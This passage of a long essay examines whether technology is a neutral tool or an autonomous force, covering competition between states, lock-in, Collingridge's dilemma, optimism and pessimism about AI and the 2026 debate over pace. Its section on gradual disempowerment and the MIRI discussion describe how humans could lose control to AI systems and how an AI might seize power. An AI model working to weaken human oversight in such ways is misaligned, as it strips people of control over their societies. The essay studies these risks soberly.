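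In the same example, the other countries could stop the process by taxing the adopters' exports until both groups grew at the same rate, which would keep the adopters' share at 10 per cent. Competition is a strong pressure only while nobody changes the rewards, and changing them takes an agreement that enough countries are willing to enforce.

Dafoe's mechanism also helps reconcile determinists with historians who find choice and accident wherever they look closely. People in one company may choose quite freely between designs over a few years, but across many countries and centuries, competition removes many of the choices that weakened those who made them. Competition does not restrict choices that have no effect on wealth or power.

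Competition between states can limit their choice about whether to adopt a technology, as it did in nineteenth-century Japan. Japan's rulers had kept the country largely closed for two centuries and could let their weapons fall behind without much danger, until American warships arrived in 1853. After that, Japan's leaders could decide how to modernise, but they might have lost their independence if they had refused to. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by others, and that leaders promote it more readily when competition between states is stronger.

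The mechanism has limits. Governments don't always know which technologies will make them stronger, and they sometimes copy each other's expensive mistakes. A society can also survive for a long time without the best technology if mountains or an ally protect it, or if it has nothing its neighbours want.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through a long series of steps that each seem reasonable, without an AI system deceiving its makers and seizing power, as many warnings describe.

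The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government therefore has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated and to avoid a revolt. People also have formal means of control, such as votes and lawsuits, but these work better when those in power depend on public cooperation.

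AI could weaken that dependence. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI because competitors that have done so charge lower prices. As other companies follow, wages make up less of the economy and the government gets most of its revenue from firms that run AI systems. It then has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to those firms, which can use their wealth to influence the law and public opinion. A country that slowed the replacement of workers might fall behind its rivals, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts.

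Kulveit's group thinks that even the owners of the AI, who seem to gain whatever control everyone else loses, might lose it too. An owner who insists on understanding each decision will be slower than a competitor who lets the AI decide, so the owners who stay in business may be those who have stopped checking. No person would then have the control that people used to have.

One objection is that people could lose influence in this way only if they failed to use the AI they had, because an AI system that really served its users would warn them and help them prevent it. But knowing about a problem is not always enough to solve it. Fishing fleets, for example, have overfished shared waters even when they knew that stocks were falling. The objection still has some force, because AI might also make it easier to negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

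Critics also doubt that influence depends so heavily on work. Pensioners have great political power in many democracies though few have jobs, and shareholders would keep an income. But pensioners' rights rest on laws and institutions that developed when governments needed most of the population. It is unclear whether such institutions would last once that need had gone.

States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence, and Kulveit's group draws on the comparison. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil generally weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no sign that oil made them less democratic, whereas Michael Ross has found that since about 1980 it has helped autocratic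 governments stay in power. The comparison is a reason for concern, but it also suggests that strong institutions can protect democracy if they are already in place.

Another objection is that a small group of people might keep control. Companies and officials who own the most capable AI could restrain competition among themselves and continue to make the decisions. Most people would be no better off, but the remedy would be different. A society can take control back from an identifiable group through elections, taxes or antitrust law. If competition has left nobody in control, the society would first have to build a body strong enough to limit that competition.

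### What would count against each view

The tool view would be doubtful if people with different aims kept getting the same result from a technology, and a different design would have changed that result. The tomato harvester seems to meet the first condition, since growers who cared about their workers had to compete with those who didn't. Testing the second would require a cheap harvester that suited small farms. If small growers with such a machine had stayed in business, the effect depended on the design as well as the users. Pitt could still say that the machine contained no values, but the claim that everything depends on the user would be false.

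The tool view would gain support if the same technology had quite different effects in countries with different laws, and if those effects changed when the laws did. Users and governments would then have the influence that the view attributes to them. Solar panels are a small example, since they suit both democracies and dictatorships.

The hardest cases for the autonomous-force view are societies that gave up a useful technology under real competition and did not suffer for it. Sweden worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1950s and abandoned them in the 1960s, although it was outside NATO and close to the Soviet Union. This counts against the idea that states adopt every powerful weapon they can build. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe's view, because Sweden may have relied on American help in a war, which would have made going without nuclear weapons less risky.

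Ellul's version is harder to test, because he could describe Sweden's decision, and the treaty that followed, as products of political technique. If every refusal can be explained this way, the theory predicts nothing. It would be testable only if it ruled out some refusal specified in advance. Heidegger's claim is not this kind of prediction, and the best evidence against it would be people who use modern machines every day without coming to see the world as stock.

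Reverse adaptation is easier to check if an organisation writes down what it wants before it buys a system. Winner's worry does not apply to the hospital if it still judges its letters by whether patients understand them, and is willing to switch the system off when patients don't. People also learn from new tools what is worth wanting, so a changed goal does not prove Winner right. It matters whether patients and doctors would endorse the change if it were pointed out to them.

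AI companies are now providing a test of Dafoe's mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models in the autumn of 2026, although they compete with each other and with companies that did not promise to wait. This is evidence against the view that competition leaves developers no choice at all. But the delays have been short, and a company with a lead can wait a few weeks and stay ahead. A long delay that rivals did not match, and that did the company little harm, would be strong evidence against the mechanism. If a company judged its safeguards inadequate but resumed work anyway because a rival was catching up, that would support the mechanism.

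## Views between tool and autonomous force

Few scholars of technology now fully accept either the tool view or the autonomous-force view. Brey (2010), in *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, dates the change to the 1980s and 1990s. Philosophers had become dissatisfied with thinkers such as Ellul and Heidegger, who criticised technology as a whole but said little about how to improve particular machines. Meanwhile, sociologists and historians were finding that people could have designed and used many technologies differently.

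However, Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* objects that nearly every influential American who speaks publicly about AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders, describes it as an independent force acting on people.

### Van de Poel's three perspectives

In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2020) distinguishes three outlooks in these debates. People who see technology as an autonomous force assume that it develops by its own laws and that its effects on society are fixed. Those who see it as a human construct assume that designers have real choices, that different designs carry different values, and that society can build the values it wants into new technology. This differs from the tool view, which holds that technology has no values of its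 own. Van de Poel prefers the co-evolution view, which holds that technology and society shape each other and neither fully determines the other. He adds that some parts of technological development are very hard to change and that new technology has unforeseen effects.

He thinks all three outlooks have something to offer on AI. Warnings that AI could end humanity, which he assigns to the autonomous-force perspective, may alert people to dangers early but give them few ideas for improving AI. The same perspective can be self-fulfilling, as when governments invest heavily in AI because they expect others to overtake them. The human-construct perspective has been more useful in practice. It underlies the work on meaningful human control and the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, under which developers should respect human autonomy, prevent harm, be fair and make their systems explicable.

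But van de Poel thinks the human-construct perspective overlooks two problems. First, controlling AI may be much harder than the perspective's supporters hope, because AI can give a country an advantage in trade and war, and some governments care little about developing it responsibly. Second, AI will have effects that no designer anticipated, partly because some systems keep learning from their surroundings. It may even change the values people judge it by, so designers can't treat today's values as fixed. Drawing on the co-evolution view, he recommends developing AI that supports people instead of replacing them, and introducing it gradually so there is time to learn.

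He prefers this view because it can include the insights of the other two and because he believes it describes the world better, though he admits that the second claim is hard to demonstrate. The first reason is weak, because a sufficiently vague view can include anything. He also concedes that many supporters of the human-construct perspective accept co-evolution. The disagreement is about how far anyone can steer a technology, and settling it requires a theory of when steering becomes difficult.

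### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes proposed an intermediate theory, which he called technological momentum. He argued that society has most influence over a technological system while the system is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it matures.

*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes London's electricity supply in the early twentieth century as an example of social influence on technology. Chicago had one consolidated system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electricity companies, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive. British engineers were as good as any, but Parliament had protected the powers of local authorities, and a large system would have crossed their often medieval boundaries.

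A growing system acquires trained staff, suppliers, customers and laws that all assume it will continue. *Momentum*, a short essay on the theory, adds that an organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, so its managers stop looking at alternatives. Americans who bought cars moved to distant suburbs, and cities dismantled their public transport. By then, going back to buses and trolleys was no longer practical, even for people who would have preferred them.

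Momentum can be overcome. In 1926 Parliament created a central board to build a national grid and standardise the frequency, even though this meant replacing or converting much working equipment. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) likewise finds considerable room for choice in Hughes's history of electric power, although early decisions limited later ones.

### How a hospital becomes locked in

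The same thing can happen inside one organisation. Suppose a hospital chooses between two cloud providers with almost equal prices and signs a three-year contract with one for a discount. It moves its files and appointments into the provider's format. Its technicians take courses in the provider's tools and use them to link the appointments to the laboratory and the pharmacy, while the people who knew the old servers retire. When the hospital hires, it asks for experience with this provider, and when a department needs new software, it picks a product that works with the existing systems.

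The table gives invented costs of leaving, in thousands of euros.

| Time with the provider | Breaking the contract | Converting data and links | Retraining and hiring | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 600 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 3 years | 0 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| 6 years | 0 | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 |

Suppose the rival charges 300,000 euros a year less for the same service. If the hospital plans five years ahead, moving would save it 1.5 million euros before switching costs. Moving would be worthwhile after one or three years with its current provider, but after six years the hospital would lose half a million euros by moving, so it stays. The provider could raise its price by almost another 100,000 euros a year before moving saved the hospital money.

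The contract lets the hospital leave every third year, but the hospital can no longer afford to do so. This gives the provider control that nobody at the hospital decided to give up. Some of the costs of leaving depend on the law, which can require providers to make switching easier.

Staying with a provider doesn't by itself prove lock-in, because the hospital may simply like the service. There is similar doubt about the QWERTY keyboard, which is often cited as an early choice that outlasted its rivals. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. Showing lock-in requires evidence that a better alternative exists and that the difficulty or expense of switching stops people from choosing it.

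### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if systems are easiest to change when they are young, acting early is difficult, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that harms become evident only as people use a technology and build social and economic life around it. That process also makes the technology hard to change.

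Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Engineers often know enough from similar cases to avoid a big mistake, such as putting refrigeration controllers with known flaws on the open internet. Late control can also work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators had used them for decades. Two conditions made this easier: a few companies made most of the gases, and substitutes were becoming available.

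Genus and Stirling say that writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but ignore his own answer to it. Since people will make mistakes, he wanted them to choose technologies that let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs where the price of a remedy is unknown. He was most suspicious of projects such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, which take years to build, need a lot of capital and depend on special infrastructure.

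Keeping this flexibility costs money. Suppose the hospital had spent 60,000 euros a year keeping its data in a format that any provider can read, and this had cut the cost of conversion after six years from 1.1 million to 100,000. Leaving would then cost 1 million and save 1.5 million, a gain of 500,000, which is more than the 360,000 spent on the precaution. A hospital that never wanted to leave would have spent the money on an option it didn't use, although having the option would have improved its bargaining position on price.

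Anyone who applies Collingridge's answer to AI has to say who should be able to correct mistakes. Publishing a model's weights is a bad choice by his standard, because nobody can recall them. A provider can correct a hosted model for all its customers in an afternoon, but a hospital that has organised its work around that model may find that decision very expensive to reverse. Collingridge offers little help with this question because, as Genus and Stirling note, he did not say how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over more powerful interests.

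### Releasing technology as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) builds on Collingridge's answer. He calls a technology experimental as long as people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. Releasing it is then an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. Predicting its effects is of limited help and can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely dangers, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet. He proposes introducing such technologies gradually, monitoring their effects and using the results to improve them.

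Medical experiments normally require the consent of the people who take part. Van de Poel doubts that this rule can work for technology, because it may be impossible to find everyone affected, and a single refusal could block something that benefits millions. He relies instead on the broader principles behind medical ethics, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them fairly. In *Prototype Ethics*, a dissertation from Delft, where van de Poel also works, Mollen (2025) continues the search for ethical rules for testing technology in the real world.

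Software is a hard test for this proposal because a company can release it to millions of people at once, though many companies release it in stages. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. If ten million people receive it at once, it harms about 100 of them. If the company starts with 300,000 users, it harms about three, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one case before the other users get the update. Somebody still has to report the case and connect it with the update. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 would have been easy to catch because computers crashed soon after receiving it. A first stage of 1 per cent would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

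Staged rollouts work less well when the harm appears only under special conditions or after a long time. Microsoft rolled out its faulty gateway fix over several weeks, and the fix then ran everywhere for more than three months before the load was high enough to trigger the failure. If doctors lose a skill over several years, a month-long trial will miss the loss.

Some effects also appear only when most people use a product. Having an AI model write an application letter may well help a job applicant if only one in a hundred does it, but if all applicants do, employers may stop reading the letters. A trial with 1 per cent of applicants, chosen at random across the country, would show only the benefit. A company could learn more by releasing the product to everyone in a few towns and comparing them with similar towns that don't have it yet. This would take months, and a company that fears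 its competitors is unlikely to do it voluntarily.

In a staged release, the company that wants to sell the product usually also runs the experiment and decides whether it succeeded, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a new drug. Van de Poel accepts that gradual experiments with AI may sound idealistic, but replies that societies came to demand extensive testing of medicines only over time.

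### Whose interests a design serves

In Feenberg's critical theory, the people who run such experiments are the main problem. He argues in *Critical Constructivism* that managers have "operational autonomy", meaning they can make technical decisions without answering to the workers, users and neighbours who live with the results. Managers may choose rationally among the options they consider, but they may never see a solution that would suit the workers or neighbours better as practical, because it would cost the company money or reduce their own control.

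Feenberg uses this view to explain why factories in capitalist and communist countries looked so alike. Many people took the similarity as evidence that modern technology requires strict control from above. Feenberg replies that the Soviet Union copied Western machines and management methods. Those machines came from employers who wanted to rely less on skilled workers, so the copies also reduced the need for such workers.

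Feenberg also thinks that users and victims can change designs, usually after a product is in use. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. Feenberg thinks many improvements in pollution control and safety came from similar exchanges between the public and experts, but people forget this once engineers treat the improvements as normal practice. He admits that the public can also be badly wrong, as in the anti-vaccine movement.

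ChatGPT users contested a provider's decision in this way when they complained about losing GPT-4o and OpenAI restored it. Their complaints changed that decision but gave them no right to take part in the next one, and OpenAI later removed the model again.

### How technology shapes what people notice

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek is more interested in the relationship between a person and a device. His mediation theory develops work by the American philosopher Don Ihde, who, as Brey explains, studied the different ways technologies come between people and their surroundings. Verbeek argues that technologies help shape what people perceive and do.

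Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the foetus as an individual separate from the mother and lets doctors measure it against a norm. If it suggests a serious condition, the parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Even parents who refuse the scan have made a choice their grandparents never faced. The scan has changed what parents are responsible for without forcing them to do anything.

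*Technology in Society*, a university textbook, names guidance, persuasion and coercion as the most common forms of such influence. Hospital software could use all three when a nurse gives a drug. It might fill in the usual dose, warn her if she enters a higher one, or keep the drug locked until she scans the patient's wristband.

Mediation matters for control because a person can have full authority over a decision and still depend on a device for her view of it. The radiologists did worse when a supposed AI system gave them a wrong suggestion, even though they were free to ignore it. Verbeek's theory directs attention to the design of the screen. The hospital could, for instance, hide the suggestion until the radiologist has recorded her own opinion. Feenberg's questions are more useful for finding out who chose the design and who benefits from it.

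### Do these views predict anything?

An essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review calls AI "neither a neutral tool nor an inevitable force" and adds that societies and AI shape each other. It is hard to imagine evidence against this mutual influence, since it would exist whether AI strengthened democracy or destroyed it. Knowing about it therefore doesn't help a minister decide whether to license a system.

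More case studies don't necessarily help. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg complains that researchers have split the question of technology into so many separate cases that it has lost its philosophical significance. He writes that Japanese and American tastes in food may differ for generations, but that this hardly matters if it is the only difference left between the two societies.

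The objection applies to the general claim of co-evolution, because that claim excludes only strict determinism and complete human mastery, which hardly anyone defends. Van de Poel's version is a little more specific, because he expects important effects that nobody foresaw. Researchers could check this by comparing early forecasts about a technology with what happened later.

Hughes's theory of momentum is easier to test. If it is right, the same law or protest should change a young system more, and at lower cost, than a mature one. Evidence that old systems with large investments are regularly as easy to redirect as new ones would count against it. But researchers have to measure maturity separately, for example by the money invested or the number of organisations connected, because the theory becomes true by definition if they call a system mature when it resists change. Collingridge's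 account can also be tested, by checking whether large projects with long building times cost more to correct than small ones.

Feenberg's theory can be tested where different owners build products for the same purpose. He blames corporate control for the collection of personal data on the internet, so services with other owners should collect less. Signal, a messaging service run by a non-profit foundation, fits this prediction because it keeps very little information about its users. But the theory can't be tested if its defenders explain every design by the interests of whoever was in charge, including designs that harmed those interests. Verbeek's general claim that technologies mediate experience is also compatible with almost any evidence, but a hospital can test a specific claim about one screen by giving half its doctors a different screen.

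The hospital could also test its own systems for momentum using Winner's method of disconnecting a system for a while. If it did this every year and recorded how much work its staff could still do, a steady decline would reveal growing dependence early enough to act on it.

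## Technological optimism and pessimism in the debate on AI

A hospital can measure how much it depends on an AI system without learning whether the system does more good than harm. Optimists and pessimists disagree about the balance of good and harm, usually for society as a whole.

"Optimist" can mean someone who expects AI to become very powerful or someone who expects it to do more good than harm. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls himself an optimist in the first sense in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, but he also finds it "inherently very scary" that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside these systems. Someone can share his forecast about AI's power and still be a pessimist because she thinks it will do more harm than good.

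### What an optimist has to believe

In *Techno-optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defined an optimist as someone who holds that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, summarise the four premises that Danaher thinks an optimist needs:

1. Facts: people can gather the relevant facts.
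2. Values: there are standards by which to judge those facts.
3. Evaluation: judged by those standards, the good outweighs the bad.
4. Technology: technology plays a crucial part in that result.

An optimist might cite child survival as evidence that technology has made life better. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, compared with about one in 25 now. The evidence for this decline is fairly good, and hardly anyone disputes that it is an improvement. It is harder to judge whether life has improved overall, because the optimist also has to count nuclear weapons and a warming climate. Technology's contribution is also open to doubt, since clean water required city governments willing to tax people for pipes and pumps, as well as the equipment itself.

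Critics of AI attack different premises. Kate Crawford accepts that AI systems can solve some problems, but she also counts the mining, energy and badly paid labour they depend on, so she disputes favourable evaluations of AI. Meredith Broussard doubts that technology can do much about social problems. More radical critics deny that there are any neutral facts or standards. Watson and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to justify any policy. It also seems to weaken the radical critics' own case, because someone who rejects every standard can't say that AI has made anything worse.

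Danaher concludes that strong optimism, the view that technology will more or less guarantee a good future, is indefensible. He defends a modest version, in which people can make a good future more likely if they work together and build institutions that develop and choose technologies well. A modest optimist can't tell a government to stand back and wait, because the good future depends on what people do.

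This may no longer count as optimism, because many pessimists would agree that technology could do more good if people cooperated, but doubt that they will. Danaher can reply that believing in success makes people more willing to work for it. That is true of some projects, but confidence can also make people careless.

A critic replied in the same journal that Danaher's definition is too demanding. Someone who expects AI to make the world much better is surely an optimist about AI, even if she has no opinion on whether good outweighs bad in the world overall. The critic proposed considering all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, then asking whether the technology's arrival would be preferable to going without it. By this test, a person who thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of improving life and a 20 per cent chance of ending it is a pessimist, even though she thinks the good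 outcome is more likely.

How much risk an optimist can accept depends on how bad the bad outcome is. If a technology brings a benefit *B* with probability 1 − *p* and a loss *L* with probability *p*, its average effect is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to welcome AI, because they may weigh the benefit and the loss differently. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss only when the benefit is more than a quarter as large as the loss. If extinction is a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good, the risk has to be below about 0.1 per cent for the expected benefit to be larger.

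### Jonas and the forecast of catastrophe

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, thought that people should not rely on averages when humanity's survival was at stake. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued for a "heuristics of fear". When forecasts conflict, his rule is "to give ear to those that warn catastrophe" (quoted in Bertrand Guillaume, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, 2019).

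One of Jonas's reasons was that the effects of modern technology reach further into the future than anyone can predict, and many are irreversible. He also argued that people may risk what is their own, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity, including people not yet born. His final reason was that humanity usually gets another chance at a benefit it misses but cannot recover from extinction.

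Jonas's rule is stricter than the precautionary principle that governments have adopted in environmental law. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Officials can weigh the cost of these measures and revise them as the science improves. Jonas thought some of the uncertainty would never go away, so the mere possibility of a catastrophe was enough reason to act.

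When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning helped prevent it or was a false alarm. Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books), and he thought it unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well. Companies spent huge sums correcting the dates in their software before the year 2000, and little went wrong. But little also went wrong in countries that had spent far less, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

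The best-known objection to precaution is that going without a technology can also cause harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers a strong version of the principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely and makes those who create a possible risk prove that it is acceptable. He rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. However, he grants in *The Paralyzing Principle* that precaution can draw attention to neglected dangers.

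Germany's nuclear policy shows what he means, because it avoided an unlikely disaster but brought about a fairly certain, less visible one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an ethics committee advised the German government that it was rational to give special weight to the size of a possible catastrophe instead of just multiplying it by its probability. Germany closed its reactors over the next twelve years. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants had replaced much of the lost electricity and that their pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year.

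Jonas could answer that his rule was about the survival of humanity, which a reactor accident does not threaten. When only one option could end humanity, the rule clearly favors the other, and Sunstein's objection is much weaker. But some supporters of AI say that refusing it could also be catastrophic, for example if a pandemic struck that only AI could have helped to stop. When catastrophe is forecast for both options, the rule cannot decide between them, and someone has to compare the probabilities after all.

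The benefits and risks of AI are easier to compare for a delay than for a permanent ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A five-year delay would then mean 50 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay made AI safer and lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, without counting future generations. If it lowered the risk by only half a point, it would save 40 million and do more harm than good by the same count. An optimist and a pessimist who agree on the benefits of AI could still disagree about the delay because they disagree about whether people would use the five years to make AI safer.

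### Is the path fixed?

The disagreement is about whether technology can be steered, and van de Poel has observed that some optimists and some pessimists both believe it cannot.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, combine optimism with an unusually firm version of this belief. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They think humanity is more like a stream running into a valley than like a ship's captain, and that barriers can delay its course but not stop it.

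Barnett and colleagues first cite simultaneous invention as evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed irrigation, cities and bureaucracies. From these cases they infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which somebody will find once the necessary earlier inventions exist.

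They then discuss technologies that people have restricted. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas could replace it. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because these have no substitute. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception but say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that replaces workers would bring large advantages quickly, so they consider it inevitable.

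They also argue that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance, cures and longer lives. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, objects that they argue at length for inevitability but spend a paragraph and a half on desirability and offer no evidence for it. The objection is fair, and the two claims are separate, since a reader could accept that full automation is inevitable and still dread it.

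The case for inevitability has weaknesses of its own. Drago, in *Technocalvinism* (2025), notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts. He also points out that governments supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. His strongest argument is that the essay's claim shifts from technology in general to technologies that give a quick, overwhelming advantage. Like Ellul's theory, the narrower claim can't be tested unless somebody says beforehand which technologies it covers.

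Kulveit, who also wrote about gradual disempowerment, adds that the essay treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed, although it could improve. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little, but much weaker evidence of what many governments could do together, because nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult.

Drago finds it telling that a company so sure of the outcome is recruiting people to bring it about. A company may think a race is inevitable and still want to win it, but it gains if talented engineers believe that refusing to join would make no difference.

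Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is an optimist who thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. Fortune (2023) reported that he had published an essay, *My techno-optimism*, in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants people to favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he calls d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" or "differential". Better ventilation, for instance, protects people from germs whether they come from nature or a laboratory, and is hard to use as a weapon.

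Advocates of a pause expect more harm than good from the present course but think people can change it. More than 33,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that an AI much cleverer than people would wipe them out, wants governments to halt development or limit it strictly. MIRI thinks disaster will follow if development continues, but it also demands an "off switch", which would make no sense if nobody could stop development. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is therefore only half right when it counts MIRI's account among those that treat the future of AI as already determined.

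Ellul comes closest to a pessimist who sees little choice, although he denied being a fatalist.

| | The path is largely fixed | People can steer |
|---|---|---|
| More good than bad | Barnett and colleagues | Buterin |
| More bad than good | Ellul | MIRI and other advocates of a pause |

### Writers who fit the table badly

Andreessen clearly belongs in the upper row, because his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that there is no material problem that more technology can't solve, and that deaths which a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". It is much less clear which column he belongs in. Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* finds two ideas in the movement he represents. One is that AI is a powerful tool for meeting human needs, so people still have to decide what they want from it. The other is that technology and markets form a machine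 that almost governs itself.

In the manifesto, Andreessen also attacks regulators and sceptics for holding progress back, which they could not do if its path were fixed. He seems to think that people can change the speed of technology but should leave its direction to the market. That puts him between the two columns, and it shows that "steering" includes at least two separate powers, changing the speed of technology and choosing its direction.

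Narayanan and Kapoor, who retested the claim that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics, are hard to place for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly. They reject determinism and call AI a tool that people can and should keep control of, so they belong in the right-hand column. But they offer their view as an alternative to both utopian and dystopian forecasts, and expect large benefits along with the accidents, inequality and misuse that other technologies have brought. They are optimists about AI only in a mild sense, but it would be wrong to call them pessimists.

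Even Buterin is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. He has put the chance that AI leads to an existential catastrophe at about 10 per cent. Under the definition that weighs outcomes by their probability, he could be an optimist about technology in general but a pessimist about AI unless people steer it.

His case shows that the two axes are separate but connected. A person's forecast for a technology usually depends on how well they expect people to govern it, so the forecast is hard to interpret unless they state that assumption.

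### Precaution and permission

The positions lead to different answers about who has to prove what, when to act and who should decide.

| Position | Burden of proof | When to act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, fixed path | On anyone who wants a delay | After harm appears | Whoever builds the technology first |
| Optimist who wants to steer | Heavier for technologies that help attackers | Build defences early, add most rules later | Many developers, funders and users |
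| Pessimist, fixed path | Makes little difference | Before dependence sets in, by refusing | People who opt out, for themselves only |
| Pessimist who wants to steer | On the developer | Before training or release | Governments acting together |

Drug approval is the usual model for putting the burden of proof on the developer. For most software, the burden is reversed, and a company may release a product unless somebody shows that it is harmful or illegal. Supporters call this permissionless innovation.

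Allowing a technology until it is shown to be harmful and blocking it until it is shown to be safe both lead to mistakes. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. In countries that allowed it, the drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. But American patients also waited years longer than Europeans for some beta-blockers, and critics of the FDA argued that many had died of heart disease in the meantime. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified but nobody can say which patients a late drug would have saved. Companies may take too much risk if they profit from a release and don't pay for all the harm it causes.

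Whether it is safe to wait for harm before acting depends on whether people can repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, gather evidence and respond through existing regulators as problems appear. They think that drastic restrictions, such as keeping powerful models in a few hands, would make society more fragile. Their approach is sensible for harms that begin small and grow slowly. MIRI argues that the harm it fears would leave nobody to respond. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what kind of failure to expect, and only secondarily about the burden of proof.

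Optimists and pessimists who want to steer AI development can recommend similar measures. In January 2025 Buterin proposed making developers and users of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Advocates of a pause want to use this kind of measure now, while Buterin would prepare it and keep it in reserve.

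Both sides also face the same difficulty over who should control the pace of AI development. A body that can stop development everywhere has a great deal of power, and the Cosmos Institute warns that attempts to manage risk can turn into illiberal central control. Advocates of a pause can reply that without such a body, the heads of a few companies decide for everyone. Both sides end up giving somebody control, because leaving the matter to the market gives it to the companies that are furthest ahead.

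### The dispute over pace in 2026

In 2026, people in the AI industry took up the argument about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to accept such evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

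Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied three days later that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Donald Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. At the end of September, on the day he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

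Amodei, Zuckerberg and Trump all expect AI to bring great benefits, so optimism doesn't explain their disagreement over who should set the pace of its development. Amodei wants companies to set it together, under outside scrutiny and with help from governments. Zuckerberg's example suggests that each company can set its own pace, and Trump's answer leaves the decision to whoever is president.

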